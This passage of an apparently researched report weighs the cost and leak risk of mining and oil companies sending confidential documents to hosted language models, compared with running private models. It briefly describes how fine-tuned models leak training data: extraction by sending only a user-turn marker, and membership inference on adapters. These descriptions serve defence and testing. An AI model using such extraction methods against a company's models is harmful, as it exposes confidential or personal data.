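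The company can also decide separately for each type of document. Suppose $1.5 million of the benefit comes from manuals, safety reports and routine letters, and the other $500,000 from exploration data. Because the $200 million loss applies only to exploration data, the break-even chance for that data is 0.25%. A manager who assesses the archive as a whole could approve it at a risk of 0.8%, although the exploration data would fail the test on its own.

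#### When waiting makes sense

No company knows its own annual probability of a leak, *p*, and its own record is a poor guide to it. If the true risk is 1% a year, a company has a 90% chance of going ten years without a leak. At 3%, the chance is still 74%, so ten years without a leak does little to show whether the risk is acceptable or terrible. A company learns more from other firms' incidents, audits and outside tests.

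Uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait if the company cares only about its average result. Waiting helps when the company expects to learn something and could not undo an early mistake. Suppose the invented company thinks the chance of a leak is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.6% a year, and expects to discover which within a year. Adoption earns an average of $1.6 million a year at the lower risk and loses $1.2 million at the higher one. Over five years, with no safeguards and no discounting, the choices compare as follows:

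- Adopting now with no way to end the exposure earns an average of $1 million.
- Waiting a year, then adopting only if the risk is low, earns $3.2 million.
- Adopting now and withdrawing completely after a year if the risk turns out to be high earns $3.4 million.

The case for waiting depends on whether a company could withdraw its text later. If the provider deletes everything within 30 days, a company that soon stops using the service ends most of its exposure, so starting early is safer. Leaving does little if copies remain for years in logs, backups or a model's weights.

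The example leaves out the risk that, during the delay, rivals will learn to evaluate drilling targets faster and take the best ground. If a year's delay would cost the invented company more than $2.2 million in lost ground, it should adopt now even if it could never withdraw its data. If the company is unlikely to learn the true risk during the year, waiting only gives up a year's benefit. A company that postpones a decision should therefore name what it is waiting for, such as an audit report or the result of a trial on non-sensitive documents.

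Averages are a weaker guide for a small explorer whose only valuable asset is one deposit. A company that could survive a $200 million loss can weigh it against years of small gains, but a leak might put the explorer out of business. On confidentiality grounds alone, small explorers should be the most cautious.

### How far behind resource companies are

The best-known US figures on business use of AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers marketing, accounting and other office work. According to Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, the measured rate rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November. Most of that increase came from the change in wording,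 so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates how quickly firms adopted AI.

The rate of AI use was 19.8% by 3 May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. The article gives no rate for mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction. Canadian and Australian statisticians have published rates for mining, but their findings conflict.

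| Country and period | What statisticians measured | All businesses | Finance | Mining, oil and gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, second quarter of 2024 | Used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months | 6.1% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| Australia, 2024–25 | Chose AI from a list of technologies the business used | 12% | 24% | 18% |

The Canadian figures come from Statistics Canada (2024), which placed mining among the three industries least likely to use AI. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports a 19.2% rate of AI use across all businesses in a survey taken in April and May 2026. The three lowest industries were now agriculture (4.5%), wholesale trade (7.9%) and construction (9.2%). If the agency had a usable figure for mining, it must have been at least 9.2%, nearly six times the rate two years earlier. But a survey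 of all industries may include few mining companies, so its estimates for them can vary widely from one survey to the next.

Ragtrader's *Retail's AI gap is a skills problem, not a spending one* cites official data showing that 18% of Australian mining companies used AI, which was above the average for all businesses and twice the rate for retailers. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*, the survey covered nearly 7,000 businesses and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. About 35% of businesses with at least 200 workers used AI, compared with 22% of medium-sized businesses and 11% of smaller ones. If mining companies used AI at the average rate for their size, about 29% of them would have to be large, or 64% medium-sized, with the rest small, to reach 18% overall. Most Australian mining businesses are small,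 so size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

European figures are of little use for judging AI adoption in mining. About 20% of EU firms with at least 10 workers used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. But its 2024 survey covered neither mining nor finance, according to EU Reporter's list of the industries included.

The most detailed figures for oil and gas come from the Dallas Fed, the regional arm of the US central bank that covers Texas, northern Louisiana and southern New Mexico. In June 2024 it gave executives examples of AI and asked whether their firms used it. Twenty-six percent said yes and 50% had no plans to. About half of the large producers used some form of AI, compared with 16% of small ones. These rates were well above the Census Bureau's national average at the time, but the Dallas Fed's question was broader, and only 16 large producers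 answered.

These surveys all count AI in general, so a mine that uses software to predict truck breakdowns counts as an AI user even if nobody there has used a hosted language model. In the 2026 Canadian survey, only 24.8% of the businesses using AI mentioned large language models, which is about 5% of all businesses. Mining companies used statistical software on ore and equipment long before ChatGPT, so Australia's 18% may be a poor measure of how willing they are to send documents to a provider.

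Measured rates of AI use also depend on which firms answer and how statisticians count them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 responses to the Census Bureau's survey, a response rate of around 10%. It gives a rate of 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) found that two thirds of 313 Texas manufacturers and service firms were using AI in May 2026, more than three times the national rate that month.

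### Does fear of leaks explain the delay?

Firms' reasons for not using AI vary widely between surveys, largely because statisticians ask different firms. The Census Bureau asks every business that does not plan to use AI why not, and the most common answer is that AI doesn't apply to them (Garcia Luna, 2026, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*). Roughly 20% cite safety concerns, and a similar share lack knowledge of what AI can do. Statistics Canada found in 2025 that 78.1% of businesses with no plans to use AI thought it was not relevant to what they sold.

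Eurostat asks firms why they have not adopted AI only if they have considered using it. Of these firms, 70.3% said they lacked expertise, 53.6% were unsure of the legal consequences and 52.7% worried about breaching data protection and privacy, according to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. Only 17.8% said AI would not be useful. AI World, which reports the same data, adds that 38.4% thought AI cost too much. Firms could give more than one reason.

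The two sets of answers are compatible. A small quarry that has never thought about AI will tell the Census Bureau that AI doesn't apply to its business, but Eurostat will not ask that quarry for its reasons. Privacy is a common objection among firms that have seriously considered AI, but a much rarer one among all businesses. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56.2% of US businesses have no plans to use AI. If 20% of these have safety concerns, they make up about 11% of all businesses. In Canada, 13.4% of all businesses named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier to AI in 2026, while 10.6% named cost.

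None of these categories covers only the fear of losing commercial secrets. Data protection law mainly concerns information about people. A firm might choose "cybersecurity or privacy" because it worries about customers' addresses, and a mining company worried about its drill results would probably choose it too. The survey figures therefore work better as an upper limit on how common this fear is than as an estimate of it.

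The Canadian data also count against confidentiality as the main cause of delay. Information and cultural businesses were the most likely to report cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier (30.9%) and also the most likely to use AI (42.3%). Businesses with at least 100 employees reported this barrier far more often than those with fewer than five (30.0% against 11.6%), but they were also more likely to use AI (27.8% against 19.9%). Concern seems to grow as firms use AI for more important work. It may limit how they use AI even where it does not stop them from adopting it.

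Banks hold extremely sensitive data under strict rules, yet finance has one of the highest rates of AI use in the American, Canadian and Australian figures. This suggests that sensitive data alone does not keep firms away from AI. However, bank employees mostly work at computers, while many mining employees drive trucks, maintain pumps or set explosives. Garcia Luna reports that fewer than 10% of businesses in agriculture, transport, construction, and accommodation and food services used AI. These industries have few secrets comparable to an ore-body model, so field work can lead to low AI use even without confidentiality concerns.

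*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, by Calvino, Costa and Haerle, also found in data from 15 countries that larger firms adopt advanced technologies more, and that the mix of industries does not explain this. In oil and gas, the size gap counts against confidentiality as the reason for delay. A small producer with one promising field has the most to lose from a leak in proportion to its size, but large producers have the most to lose in absolute terms, and they used AI more. A simpler explanation is that small firms lack specialists and enough repetitive office work to justify the effort.

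Many small producers don't expect AI to help them much. In December 2025, the Dallas Fed asked producers how much they expected AI to lower the break-even oil price for new wells over the next five years. Seventy percent of small producers expected no reduction, compared with 25% of large ones, though only eight large producers answered. One executive described smaller gains across the office, such as employees using AI to review documents when short of time. A firm that expects almost no benefit (a *B* close to zero in the arithmetic above) can reject AI without having thought about leaks.

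Old systems are another obstacle. Using a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American factories, McElheran and colleagues found that AI use in 2021 was associated with newer systems, such as cloud computing, but not with older on-premises computers. Factories most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers. A mine whose drill logs exist only on paper or in an obsolete database has to convert them before any model, hosted or private, can read them. But a company may still have old systems because it kept its data off the cloud for fear of leaks.

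Some evidence fits the confidentiality explanation better. Resources Review's *Slow uptake of AI limiting opportunities for Australian miners* describes a report that found far less use of AI in the finance departments of some of the largest mining and energy companies than in those of large businesses overall. Accountants at a mine's head office do much the same job as accountants elsewhere, so field work can't explain this gap. They also handle unpublished production figures and takeover plans. Caution about those could explain it, but so could slow purchasing or a lack of interest from senior managers.

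For mining and oil as a whole, companies seeing no use for AI, firm size and field work probably explain more of the delay than fear of leaks. Confidentiality matters most at companies that already want to use a hosted model for geology, bidding or finance, and it may decide which documents they send and to whom. A survey question about whether a company uses AI at all would miss that kind of delay, because a mining company that lets staff write safety notices with Copilot but keeps every drill log off it would count as a full adopter.

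### What individual companies did

The banks that restricted ChatGPT in 2023 soon began using language models. JPMorgan restricted it that February as an ordinary control on outside software, not in response to a particular leak, according to press reports at the time. By the summer of 2024, the bank was giving tens of thousands of employees LLM Suite, an internal portal to models made by other companies, and about 200,000 had access in 2025. The bank now controlled which models employees used and under what contract. Even earlier, in March 2023, Morgan Stanley announced that it was using OpenAI's GPT-4 to help its financial advisers search the bank's own research.

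Mining and oil companies have little reason to announce internal bans, so the public examples are mostly companies that adopted a language model. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, announced its own model, Metabrain, in March 2024. It said the model had 250 billion parameters and was trained on data covering more than 90 years of the company's history. Secrecy is an obvious reason to keep such an archive in-house, but Aramco also had a technical reason to train its own model, because general models have not been trained on most of that material.

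ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi state oil company, introduced its ENERGYai system in November 2024 for tasks such as interpreting seismic data. AIQ, which ADNOC partly owns, developed it with Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, so building its own system still involved ADNOC with outside technology companies, including a large American cloud provider. In 2025 AIQ announced a three-year, $340 million contract to deploy the system across ADNOC's exploration and production business.

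Other companies signed with hosted providers. The French oil company TotalEnergies announced in early 2024 that it would offer Microsoft's Copilot to its employees, and in 2025 it began a partnership with the French AI company Mistral. The mining company BHP uses machine learning on Microsoft's cloud to predict how to recover more copper at Escondida, its mine in Chile. The system is not a chatbot, but it required BHP to send operating data from its processing plant to a hosted service. Data about how a plant grinds ore is much less useful to a rival than a map of undrilled ground, so BHP's choice is weak evidence that it would send its exploration data too.

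ADNOC's contract averages about $113 million a year, more than 50 times the yearly benefit in the invented example. A state oil company can spread that cost over enormous production, but a small explorer that wants to keep its drill results away from providers needs a far cheaper option.

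## Running a private model on the firm's own hardware

For a few thousand dollars, a small exploration company can keep its drill results away from every AI provider by downloading an open-weight model and running it on-premises, meaning on hardware the company owns or controls. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) lists several models that run on a single $2,000 graphics card. Stronger models cost far more to run. A server for the best open-weight model of late 2026 costs about $1 million over five years.

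### Who can still read the text

When the mining company's buyer asks a private model about the supply contract, the text goes to a machine in the company's own data centre. No router, reseller or inference provider handles it, and no outside contractor rates the answer. An opponent in a lawsuit can't subpoena a provider for the text, but a court can still order the company to hand over its own copy.

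These advantages depend on who owns the machine. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for companies adopting language models, counts a firm as self-hosting if it rents graphics processors (GPUs) by the hour from a cloud company. That cloud company can technically access the text. Attackers got into Fireworks' development machines through a cloud company of this kind.

The company's own administrators can read whatever the server stores. Employees may also give a private model documents they would never send to a provider, so its logs can become some of the most sensitive text in the company. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) studied a developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, who used Claude for four weeks and a private model for the next four. Opencode, the programming assistant used with the private model, saved each session's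 message history in a local database. The company has to set and enforce its own limit on how long such records are kept, because there is no provider to delete them after 30 days.

Configuration mistakes can also send text to the wrong place. At Pegatron, the private model wrote code to contact an internal service, and the code picked up a network setting that routed internal traffic through an external relay. The company noticed the mistake because the connection failed, and might never have noticed if the relay had passed the traffic on.

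Downloaded weights are only numbers and cannot send data, so a Chinese model on a company's own server sends nothing to China by itself. The software around the weights is riskier. The sample code on *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the public download page for Moonshot AI's leading model, turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code", which lets the computer run program code that comes with the model. A careful company would inspect that code and block the server from opening connections to the internet.

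Companies also need a program that loads the model and answers requests. vLLM, a popular open-source one, has had serious flaws. One, in an optional component, let anyone who could reach certain network ports run their own code on the server until vLLM's developers fixed it in April 2025. Companies have less and less time to install such fixes. *Open-weight models*, a running account of the field by the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. A hosted provider's staff patch its servers, but a mining company with a private model has to do this itself.

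Running the model privately does not prevent overly broad file permissions, stolen employee logins or hidden instructions in documents. But a server without internet access has fewer ways to send text out, which can limit the damage from hidden instructions.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs fast only if its weights fit in the GPUs' own memory. The basic estimate is

weight memory = *N* × *b*,

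where *N* is the number of parameters and *b* is the number of bytes used to store each one. Developers usually train models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Storing each parameter with fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory but can make answers worse. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 240 GB at 16 bits and 60 GB at 4 bits.

Real files are larger than the formula predicts because the 4-bit format Pegatron used adds a scaling number for every 16 parameters and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, takes up about 465 GB instead of the predicted 377 GB. For Kimi K3, the difference affects which server a company has to buy. The predicted 1,400 GB would fit on eight Nvidia B200s, but the actual file is 1,561 GB. According to Spheron, which rents out GPUs, that is about 25 GB more than eight B200s can hold, while eight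 of the newer B300s would have about 743 GB to spare.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Using fewer parameters reduces computation, but the server still has to hold all 2.8 trillion because different tokens use different ones.

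The spare memory is for conversations. For each token, every layer of the model saves two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for the next token. The space needed is

memory per token = 2 × *L* × *H* × *d* × *b*,

where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of key-value heads (parallel parts of a layer that each save their own pair of lists), *d* the head size, or how many numbers are in each list, and *b* the number of bytes per number. The 2 counts the key and the value. With 80 layers, 8 heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB.

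Those are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights take 35 GB at 4 bits. The buyer's 20-turn conversation about the supply contract would reach about 23,000 tokens and take up 7.4 GB. If 20 employees had conversations like that at once, the server would need nearly 150 GB for them, over four times as much as for the model. Storing the keys and values at 8 bits halves this. Some newer models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, also replace part of the ordinary attention mechanism with kinds that use less memory, so the formula gives too high a figure for them.

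The table shows four possible systems. The card prices come from Pan and colleagues, and the rental price comes from Peng and colleagues. The five-year cost, which covers power, cooling and maintenance, comes from *The Reasoning Tax* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 15 GB at 4 bits | One RTX 5090, 32 GB | $2,000 for the card |
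| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 60 GB at 4 bits | Two A100s, 160 GB | $30,000 for the cards |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 465 GB | Four B200s, about 750 GB | $16 an hour, rented |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | Eight B300s, 2,304 GB | $1.013 million over five years |

Pan and colleagues assume 8 bits per parameter. At that precision, Qwen3-30B would take up 30 of the smallest card's 32 GB and leave almost no memory for processing a long contract, so a small firm would probably want the 4-bit version.

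Older hardware can also run the largest models, but it is expensive. Hyperstack, another company that rents out GPUs, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s in July 2026 for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a 30-day month.

### What it costs

A private server costs much the same whether employees use it or not, whereas a hosted service charges by the token. The private server becomes cheaper above a monthly volume of

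*V* = *F* ÷ *p*,

where *F* is the fixed monthly cost and *p* is the hosted price per million tokens. If the server costs $30,000 a month and the hosted price is $3, the break-even volume is 10,000 million tokens, or 10 billion.

Both figures are realistic for late 2026. The eight-GPU server in the table costs about $16,900 a month over five years, which leaves $13,100 for staff, roughly enough for one engineer. In October 2026, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). With seven input tokens for every output token, the average price is $3 per million tokens.

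At those prices, the buyer's whole 20-turn conversation would cost about 79 cents, so the $30,000 would pay for about 38,000 such conversations a month, or 1,800 every working day. Few mining companies have enough office staff to hold that many. The estimate also understates the cost of the private server, because it assumes one engineer, who cannot be on call every night, and one server, which has no backup. Adding a second engineer and a second server would double the break-even volume.

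#### Idle hours

A private server costs more per token when it is partly idle. Many comparisons make private servers look cheaper by assuming they always run at full capacity. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) found that Mixtral 8x7B, running on the same two GPUs, cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25. GPUs work most efficiently when they process many requests together. If a server produces a fraction *U* of its maximum output, each token costs 1/*U* times as much as at full load.

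A server used only for office work is idle most of the time, because only about 160 of the 720 hours in a month are working hours. Even if it were fully busy during those hours, its *U* would be only 22%, and each token would cost 4.5 times the minimum. To process 10 billion tokens in 160 hours, it would have to handle about 17,000 a second, most of them input. A company should test whether its server can sustain that speed before relying on a break-even figure.

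Pan and colleagues estimated that private hardware pays for itself in 0.3 to 69.3 months, depending on the model and the hosted service it replaces. They assumed full use during working hours, left out staff costs, and compared open-weight models with more expensive closed ones. The private server does much worse when compared with a hosted copy of the same open-weight model.

Pan and colleagues estimate that two A100s running gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produce 139 million tokens a month. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) lists hosted prices for gpt-oss of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens in May 2026. With the mix of input and output in Pan and colleagues' formula, a hosted provider would charge $63 for the same monthly volume, so a firm would need 40 years to recover the $30,000 price of the cards. The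 estimated output is probably too low for a server that answers many users at once. Even at ten times that output, recovering the price would take about four years, before counting electricity or wages.

#### Heavy users and small firms

Programming assistants that run unattended for hours can use enough tokens to change which option is cheaper. The Pegatron developer's assistant, which often ran unattended, processed 15.3 billion tokens in 28 days with Claude. Because the provider had cached 99.3% of the input, the bill was $8,785, or $0.57 per million tokens. Four private B200 GPUs cost $10,752 over the same period if reserved for this developer, but $2,560 if the developer was charged only for a normal share of working hours on a shared cluster. After adding labour and running costs, Peng and colleagues found the private model 43.8% more expensive than Claude with reserved GPUs and 40.1%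 cheaper with shared ones.

The shared case could suit a large oil company that already owns GPU clusters for processing seismic surveys. A company buying its first server is closer to the reserved case. Caching also increases the usage that company needs to break even, because at $0.57 per million tokens a $30,000 server breaks even only above 50 billion tokens a month.

Idle time matters much less to a small explorer with one graphics card. Spread over two years, a $2,000 card costs $83 a month even if nobody uses it. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates electricity at $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens and hardware at another $0.01 to $0.05 if the card is kept busy.

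For most other firms, the main reason to pay for a private model is confidentiality. The invented mining company would lose $200 million if its exploration data leaked to a rival. A private server at $360,000 a year would be worth buying if it cut the yearly chance of that leak by more than 0.18 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if the company also saved on hosted fees.

### How far behind the open models are

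On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model and so the likely choice for a firm that cannot use Chinese ones, was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured these gaps by finding when a closed model had first reached each open model's score on an index that combines many tests.

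Most other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI found that it averaged four months from January to May 2026. In cybersecurity, a British government institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train their models for public tests, on purpose or by accident, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a company's own documents.

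The gap also changes with each release. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Willison reported that it was three points behind the leader on another index from the same testing company. Anthropic and OpenAI then released new models, and by early December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A company that keeps the same model for two years will fall much further behind than this.

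The gap between open-weight and closed models also varies widely by task, which averages don't show. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models. Kimi scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. But it scored 31.5% on a test of rebuilding entire programs, against 65.0% for a closed model, and 39.4% against 65.8% on a set of very hard academic questions. 问舟 reports that it came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users.

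Pegatron's experience suggests that a small gap in test scores can mean much more repair work. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, against 56 for the newer of the two Claude models the developer had used. But 74.9% of the changes the developer made to the company's code with GLM were repairs, compared with 45.9% with Claude. Among changes of similar size, the odds that a change was a repair were 3.6 times as high with GLM. This was one developer on one project, and the weights' 4-bit format and the different programming assistant may have contributed to the difference. But a buyer would get both along with the model, so the comparison is still useful.

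On textbook geology, open-weight models are almost as accurate as closed ones. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026) tested 72 models on 505 questions. The best closed model got 99.8% right and the best open-weight model 98.6%, a difference of six questions. These scores suggest that a private model can handle geology well enough to summarise a report or search an archive, but multiple-choice questions drawn from published sources don't test whether it can interpret an unusual drill log. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive work.

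#### Closed models in the customer's data centre

Peng and colleagues divide models into closed ones, such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which customers can use only through a cloud service, and open-weight ones, which customers can run themselves. Google has offered a third option since 2025, making Gemini models available on Google Distributed Cloud, a system installed in the customer's own data centre that can run without an internet connection. The Canadian company Cohere and France's Mistral also sell private installations of their models.

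A company that licenses a model to run on its own hardware can get a stronger model without sending prompts to the model's maker, but it depends on the supplier for updates and usually can't inspect the software. Before signing, the company should ask which model version it will get, what usage data the system sends back, and whether the supplier's engineers can see prompts when they fix a fault.

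### Fine-tuning and retrieval

A general model isn't trained on a mining company's names for its rock types or the way it lays out a drilling report. The company can add this information by fine-tuning the model on examples from its own files. It can also use retrieval, which searches the company's documents when an employee asks a question and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and needs much more memory than running the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It leaves the original table of weights *W* unchanged and trains two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

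*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million values. At "rank" 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 262,144 values, about 0.4% as many as *W*. The company can save these two small tables, together called an adapter, as a separate file and load them only when needed.

Fine-tuning is good at teaching behaviour. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) used LoRA to train small Granite models to ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous. When the question had to draw on retrieved documents, the small models did better overall than larger models that were only given instructions, such as GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B. They also did better on questions about banking and telecommunications, which their training had not covered.

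Fine-tuning is much weaker at teaching facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They asked it to write articles on the same AI topics and used software to check its claims against the originals. The share of correct claims rose only from 32.9% to 37.7%. GPT-J dates from 2021 and a newer model might learn more, but fine-tuning is unlikely to turn a model into a reliable database of drill results.

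Retrieval adds the actual source passage to the model's prompt. *RAG for Geoscience* (2025) describes it as a cheap way to adapt a model to a specialist field without fully retraining it. Retrieval fails when the search misses the right document or the model misreads the retrieved text.

| | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better for style, vocabulary and procedure | Better for particular facts, if the search finds them |
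| Updating | Train again | Add the new document to the index |
| Deletion | Discard the adapter and train a new one without the document | Remove the document from the index, caches and logs |
| Access for each user | Anyone who can use the model may draw on all its training data | The software can search only files that the user may open |

Retrieval is the safer starting point for confidential files because access is easier to control and files are easier to delete. If a joint-venture partner ends its agreement and demands its well data back, the company can remove the files from the index the same day. If the company had fine-tuned a model on the data, it would have to train again and would need a record of which adapters had used it. A company that needs fine-tuning can train one adapter for each group of employees with the same permissions, since adapters are small.

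The two methods also work together. *GeoGPT-RAG Technical Report* (2025) describes a geoscience system fine-tuned partly on examples of how to use retrieved passages. Experts checked its answers to 70 questions about petroleum exploration and found 60 (85.7%) correct. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 76% to 92%. That is good enough to help a geologist find and summarise reports, but a geologist would still have to check the answers before anyone used them to place a well.

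A company can also fine-tune a model through a hosted service, but it has to upload its training examples, which may be a selection of its best documents. OpenAI's zero data retention does not cover fine-tuning.

### What a fine-tuned model can reveal

Suppose the mining company fine-tunes a private model on its contracts, board papers and drill logs and lets every employee use it. A truck dispatcher without access to board papers could then get the model to repeat a sentence from one. Models can memorise training text wherever they run, and the company's file permissions don't apply to text memorised in the weights.

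In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero and colleagues extract training data from open-weight models using only the marker that opens a user's turn. They recovered material even from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and might seem less likely to make a model memorise its examples. The attacker has to control the exact text that reaches the model. Hosted chat services normally add the markers themselves, but an engineer with direct access to a private server can send the model any text.

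The company should also protect an adapter file as carefully as the documents it was trained on. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, notes that methods for extracting fine-tuning data often assume the attacker has both the original and the fine-tuned weights. The original weights of an open model are public, so an employee who copies the adapter has both.

Membership inference is a weaker attack that tests whether a particular text was in the training data. A rival might use it to find out whether the company had trained on a draft offer for a certain mine. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested such attacks on models fine-tuned with LoRA. The best attack on each of three datasets scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is too unreliable to prove that a particular document was in the training data, but it shows that a model can still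 reveal information about that data when fine-tuning trains only 0.4% of the values.

Companies can test whether their own models leak training data before releasing them. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an easily copied method. The experimenters fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails, repeating some of them different numbers of times. They gave each model the text that came before a phone number and recorded how it continued. A mining company could plant invented ore grades in its training data and try to extract them the same way.

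### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect a model. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

*ε* sets the strength of the guarantee, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. If *ε* is close to zero, the trained model would be almost the same with or without the example, so nobody could learn much about the example from the model. Larger values of *ε* give weaker guarantees.

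*DP-SelFT* (2026) describes the usual method, which works during training. For each training example, the software calculates how that example would change the model's weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size to limit each example's influence, then adds random noise before updating the weights.

The method works well against known attacks. In *LoRA-Leak*, it lowered the scores of the best membership attacks to about 0.5, the same as guessing. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) found nearly the same on a smaller model with *ε* at 10. The formal guarantee at that setting is very weak, because it allows one example to make some outcomes 22,000 times as likely. The protection in these tests was much stronger than the guarantee, but a future attack might be more effective.

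Differentially private fine-tuning lowers accuracy. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, the share of correct claims about AI topics fell from 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 33.8% with *ε* at 16 and 31.6% with *ε* at 8, slightly below the model with no fine-tuning. The drop at 16 could have been due to chance. On science articles, where the original model already knew more, scores fell from 56.1% to about 53.5% at both settings. In a separate test, models trained this way learned a fact only after it had appeared several times.

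Training also becomes slower. It took 7 to 31 times as long in *LoRA-Leak*, which calls the method impractical for real use. *DP-SelFT*, published in May 2026, proposes training only selected parts of a model to reduce the loss of usefulness, but says that this loss is still often substantial.

Companies also need to check what counts as one example under the privacy guarantee. Ramesh and colleagues protected each passage of 512 tokens separately. The buyer's 10,000-word contract would fill about 26 such passages, so the guarantee for the whole contract would have an *ε* about 26 times as large. The guarantee is also weaker for a bid price that appears in dozens of emails. If the price appears only once, the model probably won't learn it, and employees who need it will have to get it through retrieval.

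## Using a hosted model while limiting what the provider can read

A company that wants a closed model, or has too little work to keep a private server busy, has to send text to someone else's machines. It can still choose which companies receive the text, remove secrets before sending it, or use hardware designed to stop the provider from reading it. It can also divide the work between a hosted model and one it runs itself. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), Dragos thinks that for most teams only the most sensitive tasks justify running a model themselves.

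### Contract and cloud controls

Contracts and cloud settings do the least to reduce how much an enterprise must trust the provider. With them, fewer companies handle a prompt and outsiders have fewer ways to reach it, but the provider can still read everything.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with the company that runs the model | Copying by routers and resellers | The provider, its suppliers and anyone who breaks into them | Fewer models and less price competition |
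| Named list of sub-processors, with notice of changes | Undisclosed suppliers, if the provider keeps its word | The suppliers on the list | Staff time to review changes |
| Regional processing | Processing in countries the firm has ruled out | Foreign legal demands on the provider | Sometimes a surcharge |
| Private network link | Eavesdropping on the public internet | Everything inside the provider's systems | A small fee and some network engineering |
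| Customer-held encryption keys | Reading stolen disks and backups | Text that a model is processing | A lost key makes the stored data unreadable |

A firm that needs a router can choose the inference providers itself and avoid reseller marketplaces, as Dragos advises. Dragos also tells customers to confirm that a privacy setting really changes where requests go. One way is to request a model that the router offers only through providers that store data, with storage forbidden. The router should reject the request, and if it returns an answer instead, the setting isn't working.

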